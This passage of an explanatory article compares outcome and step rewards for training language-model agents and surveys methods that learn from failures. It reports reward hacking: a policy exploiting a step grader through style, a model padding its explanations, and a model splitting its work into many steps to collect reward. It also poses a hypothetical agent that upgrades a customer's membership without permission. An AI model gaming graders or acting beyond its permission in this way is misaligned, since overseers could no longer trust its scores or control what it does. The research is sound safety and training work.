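The coverage assumption is a bigger problem for language models. Suppose a task has ten steps with two choices at each, and the recorded attempts choose evenly. A new policy always takes the first option. If earlier choices don't affect the situation at each step, $C$ is 2. If the situation includes the whole history, as a language model's context does, only one in 1,024 recorded attempts follows the new policy's path, and $C$ is 1,024. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that covering situations becomes essentially the same as covering whole attempts when a model adds one token at a time to its context.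 The guarantee for step rewards also depends on $C$, so the comparison still holds, but both guarantees become too weak to be useful.

In a follow-up, Chen, Jia and colleagues, in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that collect their own attempts. They found an algorithm that gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy after roughly

$$\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

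attempts, where $C_{\text{cov}}$ measures how hard the possible situations are to explore. But they also constructed a two-step problem in which seeing only the total is disastrous. The reward depends on $d$ unknown numbers. With a reward after each step, the number of attempts required grows with $d^2$, while with only the total it grows exponentially with $d$. Doubling $d$ therefore multiplies the first number by four but roughly squares the second, and no algorithm can avoid this.

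These results treat a step reward as one part of the final score. A person who marks the first mistake in a solution instead judges whether the reasoning so far can still be trusted. A model can get a perfect final score without sound reasoning, so the equivalence theorem doesn't show that training on results would reduce the number of successes reached through flawed reasoning.

### Which step rewards preserve the goal

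Developers often estimate step rewards from results, for instance by restarting attempts from the middle. Jia and colleagues showed that some estimates preserve the best policy and others don't. Take any reference policy $\mu$, such as an earlier version of the agent. If the reward for each action is its advantage under $\mu$, the rewards for a new policy $\pi$ add up on average to its improvement over $\mu$:

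$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t A^\mu(s_t,a_t)\Big]=V^\pi(s_0)-V^\mu(s_0)$$

The last term is the same for every new policy, so the policy with the highest step rewards also has the highest final score. This isn't true of Q-values, the average return after each action.

Suppose the reference policy guesses the number of paid bags and succeeds 60% of the time. If it looked up the allowance rule instead, it would misread it and fail. A new policy could look up the rule, read it correctly and always succeed.

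| Step reward | Plan | First step | Second step | Total | True success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-value | Guess, then book | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 60% |
| Q-value | Look up the rule, then apply it | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 100% |
| Advantage | Guess, then book | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| Advantage | Look up the rule, then apply it | −0.6 | +1 | +0.4 | 100% |

Grading each step by its Q-value, the chance of success after that step, rewards the guessing plan twice for the same 60% chance, so it scores higher than a plan that always works. Grading by advantage rewards a step only for how much it changes the chance of success.

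Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, give a general condition. For each history $h$, let $\mathcal A_S(h)$ be the actions that allow the highest total of step rewards from then on, and $\mathcal A_{\text{out}}(h)$ the actions that allow the best average result. Every policy that maximises the step rewards also maximises the result if and only if

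$$\mathcal A_S(h)\subseteq\mathcal A_{\text{out}}(h)\quad\text{for every } h$$

Grading each step can teach an agent to guess the baggage allowance, which succeeds 40% of the time, instead of checking it, which succeeds 80% of the time. Suppose guessing earns a bonus on top of the final score because entering a number looks like progress. With a bonus of 0.3, checking still earns more on average, 0.8 compared with 0.7. With a bonus of 0.5, guessing earns 0.9 on average, so an agent that maximises its reward will guess. The two actions tie when the bonus is 0.4.

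Step rewards can therefore be inaccurate and still teach the right policy, as long as the best action keeps the highest total. Wu and colleagues prove that it does if the error in every action's total is less than half the gap between the best action's total and the next highest. In this example the gap is 0.4, so errors below 0.2 don't change which action ranks first.

A method called *potential-based shaping* guarantees that the ranking doesn't change. Developers give each situation a number $\Phi(s)$, with 0 for the end of an attempt, and add $\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$ to the reward at each step. Over the whole attempt, these additions sum to $-\Phi(s_0)$, which the agent can't affect. If $\Phi$ is the value of each situation, the reward at each step becomes the temporal-difference error used earlier to divide blame among steps.

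### When the grader can be fooled

Learned step graders, which papers call process reward models or PRMs, have no such guarantee. In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), researchers used GRPO to train a policy to maximise one grader's scores. The average score on competition problems outside the training set rose from 0.246 to 0.641. When the researchers reworded the solutions without changing the mathematics, the average fell to 0.472, so 43% of the gain came from style. The rest wasn't real progress either, because the share of right answers stayed close to zero throughout.

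*VeriGate* (2026) attributes such failures to imperfect training labels and to differences between the solutions a grader learned from and those it later judges. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a large public collection of human step labels, are wrong. They also cite evidence that a fixed step grader becomes less accurate as the policy changes during training. In one experiment they describe, using a step grader's scores as the reward reduced a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K from 71.11% to 31.16%. Consulting the grader only when every attempt in a group had failed kept the model from exploiting it in this way.

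Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task in which they could grade answers exactly. A program allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role. A 4-billion-parameter model states the decision and names the features that explain it. There are only 124,416 possible cases, so the researchers could work out which features mattered in each one. The exact score falls if the model names irrelevant features or leaves out necessary ones. They trained the model with different graders, then measured the exact score on rules the model hadn't seen. Two of the figures come from two training runs.

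| Grader used in training | Exact score afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| No further training | 0.731 |
| Exact score | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Decision only | 0.714 |
| Full marks if the named features are enough to settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Exact score, but computed with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | 0.865 |
| Exact score, with a 15% chance of misreading each feature | 0.678, 0.648 |

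The model already got the decisions right, so scoring only the decision gave no signal in 137 of 150 updates. The test therefore favoured process supervision, because the decisions had no room to improve and the exact score measured only the explanations.

The grader that gave full marks to any explanation with sufficient features did not penalize unnecessary ones, so the model learned to add more. In one late example, the model named eight features when three were enough to settle the decision. That grader's score reached 0.940 while the exact score fell. The language-model judge and the grader with a missing rule did no measurable harm, because they still ranked most explanations in the right order.

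Another drawback of grading in detail is that each additional feature can be misread. With a 15% error rate on each of ten features, about 80% of attempts contain at least one error.

Arunkumar and colleagues recommend testing how often a grader scores the worse of two explanations higher before using it in training. A grader that scores only the decision does this 50% of the time, no better than chance, and the sufficient-features grader does it 21% of the time. When they repeated the experiment with different software and settings, training with the sufficient-features grader lowered the score in all ten comparisons, by 0.017 to 0.096. These drops were smaller than the original drop of 0.218, and they couldn't explain the difference.

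### What step grades add in practice

The clearest recent gain from step grades comes from a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained on GSM8K with GRPO in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*. Their process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for writing far too many steps.

| Reward | Right answers | Logically valid reasoning |
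| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 33.1% | 56% |
| Result only | 53.8% | 40% |
| 10% steps, 90% result | 49.3% | – |
| 50% steps, 50% result | 57.4% | – |
| 90% steps, 10% result | 61.1% | 60% |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |

Step grades improved accuracy by ten points but produced the least valid reasoning. The paper's abstract describes the reasoning as more valid, which conflicts with the paper's results. The validity figures come from only 45 questions, so 22% is ten solutions and 40% is eighteen. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a model can produce matching calculations in an argument that contradicts itself. The models trained with step grades often wrote long, repetitive solutions.

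The accuracy gain may come from something other than knowing which steps were right. The last calculation in a reference solution is usually the answer, so the process reward partly grades the result too. The process reward also gives partial credit, which lets GRPO learn from groups of attempts where every final answer is wrong.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, ask less of the step grader. They use it only on wrong solutions, and only to find the first mistake. In a sample of 3,000 wrong solutions, 88% began with at least one correct step, and on average the first 34% of the steps were correct. Their method, VPPO, gives every token of a right solution a score of 1. In a wrong solution, tokens before the first mistake score 0.5 and the rest score 0. It then subtracts the group's average. If the correct part makes up a third of each wrong solution, a group of eight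 gets these advantages:

| Right solutions in the group | Tokens in right solutions | Wrong solutions, before the mistake | Wrong solutions, from the mistake on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | +0.33 | −0.17 |
| 2 | +0.63 | +0.13 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +0.42 | −0.08 | −0.58 |

Unlike ordinary GRPO, VPPO can learn from a group in which every attempt failed. In the last row, even the correct steps get a small penalty. For already capable models, Liu and colleagues recommend replacing such penalties with zero.

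VPPO beat GRPO by 1.4 to 1.9 points on three Qwen3 models, averaged over eight sets of mathematics problems. Mixing the average step score into the reward did worse than GRPO on all three models, by 1.4 to 3.1 points. So the same kind of grader can improve or worsen results, depending on how much of its output the training uses.

The model learned to exploit even this limited use. The grader recognised steps by labels such as "Step 1" and "Step 2", so the model split its work into many small steps to get more of its text rewarded before the first mistake. Liu and colleagues largely stopped this by withholding the reward from the last stretch before the mistake. VPPO also rewards every token of solutions that reach the right answer, so it doesn't discourage flawed steps in those solutions.

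Liu and colleagues also tested whether a model could solve more problems by continuing from the correct beginnings of its failed attempts. On 8 of 30 competition problems, the model failed all 32 attempts but then succeeded from one of these beginnings. However, each beginning got 32 new tries, up to 1,024 per problem, so some of these successes may be due only to the extra tries.

The theoretical argument for VPPO is stronger. It concerns a tree of reasoning steps in which very few paths lead to the right answer. With only a final score, the number of attempts a standard algorithm needs grows at least as fast as $2^H/H$, where $H$ is the number of steps. With VPPO's rewards, it grows roughly in proportion to $H$. For 20 steps, leaving out constants, that is about 52,000 compared with 20. The equivalence theorem helps little in such a tree because each path leads to situations that no other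 path reaches. In practice, the size of the saving depends on how reliably the grader finds the first mistake.

### Supervising the process for safety

Apart from accuracy, grading steps may help people notice when a system gets attractive results by deceptive or unethical means, because, as Uesato and colleagues point out, people have to understand a step to demonstrate or select it. The researchers cite a 2022 argument by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun that training on outcomes may produce strategies people find hard to understand.

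The booking agent might discover that it can make a suitcase free by upgrading the customer's membership without permission. If the final check covers only the reservation, training on results would reinforce this trick, but a person who reads each step would reject it.

Step rewards that preserve the best policy for the final score don't provide this protection. If the unauthorised upgrade leads to the highest score, its advantage is positive and it remains the best action under potential-based shaping. Process supervision prevents the trick only if a person's disapproval can outweigh the effect on the score.

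In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval). It trains the agent to maximise only the reward for its current step, which includes an overseer's approval, so training can't reinforce the membership upgrade merely because it makes a later step succeed. The overseer can still approve a step because it seems likely to be useful later, so the agent can learn plans whose benefits the overseer foresees.

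An agent graded on each step may never learn a good strategy that the overseer doesn't recognise. Human grading is also slow and inconsistent. Uesato and colleagues discarded about 20% of their labelled data because annotators disagreed too often or a problem was ambiguous, even though the problems were school-level sums.

Learned graders can sometimes take over most of the work of grading steps. Uesato and colleagues' answer-trained reward model did so because, in simple arithmetic, sound steps are a good sign of a right answer. But in the booking example, the unauthorised upgrade is a good sign of a high score, so a grader trained on scores would learn to approve it. For safety, the labels must come from people's judgement of the steps, or from a grader that reproduces it. Even then, the agent may learn to make bad steps look good, as Arunkumar and colleagues' model learned to pad its explanations.

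### When chance affects the result

Step grades can help a lot in a random environment if the grades themselves don't depend on luck. The final result is an error-prone way to grade the choice between checking the baggage allowance and guessing. Grading by the result accepts 80% of checks and 40% of guesses, so $J$, the difference between the two rates, is 0.4. A step grader that accepts 90% of checks and 20% of guesses has a $J$ of 0.7. Telling the two choices apart by two standard errors takes about ten attempts of each with result grades, but about two with step grades. The benefit is larger for choices that barely change the odds of success, because a grader who knows the airline's rules can judge those choices as reliably as any others.

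However, *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that it is often unclear whether an individual action is correct, so developers have to estimate this from eventual outcomes. Step grades based on those estimates again depend partly on luck. The paper's alternative is to have a program check each step against the tool's declared inputs and outputs. This check doesn't depend on luck, but it could confirm that the number of bags is a whole number without showing that it is right. The share-picking experiment also suggested that a judge who can't recognise a good decision doesn't help.

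A step's grade also has to account for what the step makes possible later. Wu and colleagues tested this with agents that had to identify a hidden target using tools with noisy readings. Each call carried a penalty, and the number of calls was limited. The researchers knew all the probabilities, so they could calculate the best policy exactly. Agents trained on the final result came close to it. Agents rewarded for the immediate progress from each call learned to act as if that call would be their last.

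Wu and colleagues then increased the credit each call received for the progress that followed it. The agents' choices moved from the short-sighted rule towards the best policy. Once the credit for later progress shrank by only 5% per step, the step rewards no longer favoured a wrong action in any of the test situations. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model showed the same contrast between result rewards and immediate step rewards when it received the tasks in ordinary language. These were small tasks with hand-written graders, but they illustrate why MONA needs a far-sighted overseer. MONA gives a step no credit for later rewards, so all the foresight has to come from the overseer's approval.

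## Can an agent learn more by working out why it failed?

A failed attempt leaves a record of tool replies, error messages and the agent's own reasoning, but ordinary outcome-based training uses only the score. Other methods have the agent, or a second model, read the record and work out what to do differently. These methods often need far fewer attempts, but they depend on correctly explaining the failure.

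### Treating a miss as a success somewhere else

One early method lets an agent learn more from failures without working out why they happened. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hockey player whose shot passes to the right of the net. A standard algorithm learns little from this except that the shot failed. But the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so it shows how to hit that spot.

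The agent's policy takes the goal as one of its inputs. After each attempt, the algorithm stores the record of it twice, once with the original goal and once with the outcome the agent reached as the goal, which makes the second copy a success. The algorithm can learn from both copies because the goal affects what the agent does but not the effects of its actions.

"Hindsight Experience Replay" tested relabelled goals on a puzzle in which an agent flips one bit at a time and the reward changes only when the whole row matches a target. With 40 bits there are over a trillion possible rows, so an untrained agent practically never succeeds. A standard algorithm, DQN, solved the puzzle with up to 13 bits on its own and up to 50 with relabelled goals. Relabelling also made it possible to train a robot arm to push, slide and lift objects using only pass/fail rewards.

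The method suits tasks where a failed attempt achieves something else worth knowing how to do. For example, an attempt that books a trip to Boston by mistake still shows how to book a trip to Boston, but one that ends without a booking because of an outage provides no useful example.

Chance also distorts the relabelled records. In the earlier case of two goals and two actions, each action reaches its own goal 60% of the time. Suppose the agent picks goals and actions at random and stores every attempt twice, once with the original goal and once with the goal it reached. Action A then appears to reach goal A in 82% of the records that pair them, because every relabelled copy is a success. *ARCHER* (2018) tries to counter bias in this method and links that bias to hindsight bias in people.

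### Writing down a lesson

Language models can describe a mistake in words. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, built a loop around this ability:

1. The agent attempts a task.
2. A grader scores the attempt.
3. A language model reads the attempt and the score, and writes a short note on what went wrong and what to do instead.
4. The agent tries the same task again with the note in its prompt.

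The model's weights never change, and the agent keeps only its most recent notes, usually one to three. On ALFWorld's simulated household tasks, the agent solved 130 of 134 within 12 rounds. The same agent without notes stopped improving after six or seven. On questions from HotpotQA, giving the model a written note along with its previous attempt scored 8 points higher than giving it the attempt alone.

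These results measure success after several tries at the same task, so they don't show that a lesson helps with a different task. In the HotpotQA test, the agent also found out after each try whether its answer was correct.

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving an agent one task after another. After each task, a language model judges whether the attempt succeeded, without seeing the right answer. It then writes lessons, drawing strategies to repeat from successes and pitfalls to avoid from failures. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and the advice. When a new task arrives, the system finds lessons from similar tasks and adds them to the agent's instructions.

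On WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, these were the success rates in per cent:

| Model | No memory | Memory of successful routines only | ReasoningBank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5 | 44.1 | 48.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 | 47.6 | 53.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7 | 40.8 | 46.3 |

On the shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 46.5% with lessons from successes alone and 49.7% with lessons from failures as well, a difference of only about six tasks. With the memory of routines, adding failures lowered the score from 44.4% to 42.2%, so failures seem to help only if the system treats them as things to avoid.

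Flash's overall score rose further, from 48.8% to 51.8%, when it made five attempts at each task and compared them before writing lessons. The comparison is meant to filter out conclusions that fit only one attempt. Ouyang and colleagues compared their method with other kinds of memory but not with training on scores.

### Rewriting the agent's instructions

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) did make that comparison. Its method improves a model's prompt without changing the model's weights. It runs the current prompt on a small batch of tasks and collects the reasoning, tool calls, scores and any text from the grader, such as a compiler's error message. A language model reads this record and proposes new instructions. The method then runs the new prompt on the same batch and keeps it only if the score rises.

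Prompts that pass go on to a larger set of validation tasks. A search that always revises the prompt with the best average score tends to get stuck, so GEPA chooses which prompt to revise from those that score best on at least one validation task, excluding any that another prompt beats overall. On four of the tests, this raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points for always revising the prompt with the best average.

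The table compares GEPA with GRPO on Qwen3-8B. GRPO used 24,000 attempts for each test.

| Test | Before | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| PUPA (protecting private information) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
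| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA did best on tasks with tricks that can be put into words. In its HotpotQA prompt, for example, the second search is meant to look for what is missing, because the first usually covers only one part of the question. GRPO did better than GEPA on the AIME competition problems, perhaps because instructions do little to make up for a lack of mathematical skill.

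GRPO's gain of one point on HotpotQA looks weak. In Damani and colleagues' calibration study, rewarding correctness raised a similar model's accuracy on HotpotQA questions by 23 points, although that model received the paragraphs and didn't have to search for them. A better-tuned GRPO run might therefore narrow the gap. Agrawal and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights in their main GRPO runs, but they report a similar result when training all of the model's weights.

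Written lessons developed for one model can also help another. Prompts that GEPA developed for Qwen3-8B raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini from 53.0 to 62.0.

### Training on the error message

A long prompt takes up space and the agent has to read it every time. Two methods from 2026 use text during training so that the model no longer needs it afterwards.

In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) have the model judge its own failed answer after seeing the feedback. The model first writes an answer $y$ to task $x$. The environment returns feedback $f$, such as a division-by-zero error with its line number. The same model then rereads its answer with the feedback in its prompt, and the algorithm compares the probabilities it gives to each possible next token $v$ with and without the feedback:

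$$A_t(v)=\log\frac{\pi(v\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Suppose the agent entered 1 paid bag, which its policy had given a probability of 60%, while the correct entry, 0, had 1%. The feedback mentions a free suitcase, and with it the model gives 0 a probability of 50% and 1 a probability of 15%. Entering 0 therefore gets an advantage of log 50, or about +3.9, and entering 1 gets about −1.4. The feedback shifts probability to the correct number, whereas an ordinary penalty moved most of it to another wrong number because the policy already favoured that number. HCAPO's hindsight judgement, by contrast, can't distinguish between the steps of a failed attempt.

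Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 131 recent programming problems from LiveCodeBench. Their method raised accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% under GRPO, and reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. Half of each problem's final tests were available during training, so the figures are better evidence of the difference between the methods than of skill on new problems.

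Part of the gain came from the feedback itself. With the advantages averaged over each answer, so that every token got the same one, the method still beat GRPO, though by less. The method also works without error messages if another attempt at the task succeeded, because that attempt can serve as the feedback. On science questions and tool use, this version averaged 70.2%, against 66.6% for GRPO.

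The method needs a model that can interpret the feedback. It helped larger Qwen3 models more than smaller ones, and on Qwen2.5-1.5B it did worse than GRPO. Hübotter and colleagues also acknowledge that its advantage estimates are biased, meaning that the resulting updates don't average out to the one that would raise the score fastest. For example, if the feedback reports an outage, the model may then treat the call to that service as a mistake, even though the policy had no information about the outage when it made the call.

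*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a critic's comments instead. The model answers, a larger model criticises the answer, and the first model revises it. In one version, the model then learns to give the revised answer straight away.

The choice of baseline matters here. If a quarter of the first answers are right and every revised answer is right, comparing the revised answers with one another gives them all an advantage of zero. Song and colleagues compare them with the average first answer, so each gets +0.75. Their other version adds a second exercise to ordinary training, in which the model predicts what the critic will write. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answering once, without a critic:

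| Test | Before | GRPO | Learning revised answers | Predicting criticism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH-500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5% | 5.8% | 8.8% | 8.3% |

The gains are very large on puzzles and small in mathematics. Replacing the critic's comments with a statement of whether the answer was correct gave worse results, so the content of the comments matters. But the critic, a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, was about 30 times the size of the model being trained. GRPO used no such critic, so some of the gain may be knowledge transferred from the larger model.

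### Can models find the mistake?

All the methods that use text assume that a model can tell what went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Who&When, a collection of 184 failures by teams of language-model agents. For each failure, the model has to identify the earliest *decisive* mistake. A mistake is decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to match, would have turned the failure into a success.

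The best method for identifying which agent caused a failure was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for identifying which step caused it was right only 14.2% of the time. On a hand-designed team of agents, the best accuracy for identifying the step was under 9%.

Newer methods do better. *FALAT* (2026) reports finding the exact step in 46.0% of failures by automatically generated teams and 29.1% of failures by a hand-designed team. Claude Sonnet 4, the best model tested without a special method, found it in 38.8% and 18.9%. That model dates from 2025, so current models may do better. FALAT's wrong answers were often close to the right step, which may be enough for a developer who wants to know where to look.

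Some of the errors may be in the labels. The three experts who labelled Who&When spent 84 hours on it and were unsure about 15–30% of their labels. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that models score badly largely because such tests accept only one explanation when several are reasonable. Uncertain labels can't explain all of the original result, though, since a model that agreed with the experts wherever they were sure would have scored at least 70%.

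*ReCast* (2026) describes a newer collection, Who&When Pro, whose makers inserted an error into successful attempts and kept the 12,326 cases in which the attempt then failed. They know which step is responsible because they put the error there, although inserted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. *DeFA* (2026) reports that some of these failures still have more than one acceptable answer as to which step was responsible.

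Training can improve diagnosis without anyone labelling steps. In September 2026, *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* reported that its method, which rewards only judgements of the final result, made three Qwen models better at finding the first mistake in agents' attempts, by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points. The best of them went from 43.7% to 49.1%. On mathematics, where the score also counts recognising solutions with no mistake, the same model went from 60.3 to 85.2.

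In mathematics, a wrong answer nearly always means a wrong step, so judging the answer well requires checking the steps. An agent can fail because it left something out, found too little evidence or searched in the wrong places, even if no single step looks wrong. The paper expresses this difference as a lower limit on how much the model's written thoughts $Z$ must reveal about the correctness of the steps $Y$:

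$$I(Z;Y\mid R)\ \ge\ H(D\mid R)-H_b(P_e)-H(D\mid Y,R)$$

Here $R$ is what the model has worked out before it starts writing, and $D$ is whether the attempt succeeded. The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the result at that point. The second depends on $P_e$, how often the model misjudges the result, and is zero if it never does. The last is the uncertainty about the result that remains even when the correctness of every step is known.

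Luck makes the last term large. In the earlier booking example, that term is 0.65 bits of the score's 0.98 bits. A model that starts with no other information and learns to judge every result perfectly must therefore have worked out at least 0.33 bits about the plan, but possibly no more.

### What to learn from an outage

Who&When requires each failure to be traced to one responsible agent and one mistaken step, but a failure caused by an outage may have neither. The experts sometimes had to visit the websites to find out whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. An agent that writes its own lessons also has to tell these two cases apart.

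Suppose the booking agent can use two sites. The main one leads to a correct booking in 80% of attempts, and outages stop one attempt in ten. The other site succeeds 60% of the time. After an outage on the main site, the agent could draw either of two lessons. If half of all outages are over by the time it retries, these are its prospects:

| Lesson | Later bookings that succeed |
| --- | --- |
| None | 80% |
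| "Never use this site" | 60% |
| "If the site is down, retry later" | 84% |

Under GRPO, one unlucky failure would make the agent only slightly less likely to use the main site, whereas a written rule can change its behaviour completely from the next booking on. An agent that follows the rule "never use this site" stops collecting the evidence that would prove the rule wrong, as in the hot stove effect. Reflexion limits the damage because it keeps few notes and uses them on the same task. ReasoningBank simply adds new lessons to the old ones, so a false rule could affect many later tasks.

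A clear error message makes it easier for an agent to learn the better lesson from a failure, but when a tool returns old data without warning, the agent sees no cause for the failure except its own choices.

GEPA tests each new prompt, which offers some protection, but the result of that test can also depend on luck. Suppose a batch has three bookings, each of which has a 10% chance of being hit by an outage and otherwise succeeds. An outage makes one booking fail, and the model adds a useless instruction to the prompt. When GEPA runs the batch again, there is a 73% chance (0.9³) that all three bookings succeed and the instruction appears to have helped. The larger validation set should catch many such mistakes. Running the old and new prompts under the same outages would catch more of them at the start.

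Ouyang and colleagues came close to measuring how much harm false lessons do. Their judge was right about whether an attempt had succeeded only 72.7% of the time. They replaced it with simulated judges that gave wrong verdicts at random, so the system sometimes wrote warnings about successful attempts and praised failed ones. Success rates on the shopping tasks were similar with judges that were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and highest with a perfect judge.

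Those errors were random, so the false lessons probably varied, but outages on one popular site could repeatedly produce the same false rule. To measure this effect, developers could add outages on a fixed schedule, count the lessons in which the agent blames the site, and check how often it still avoids the site after the outages end.
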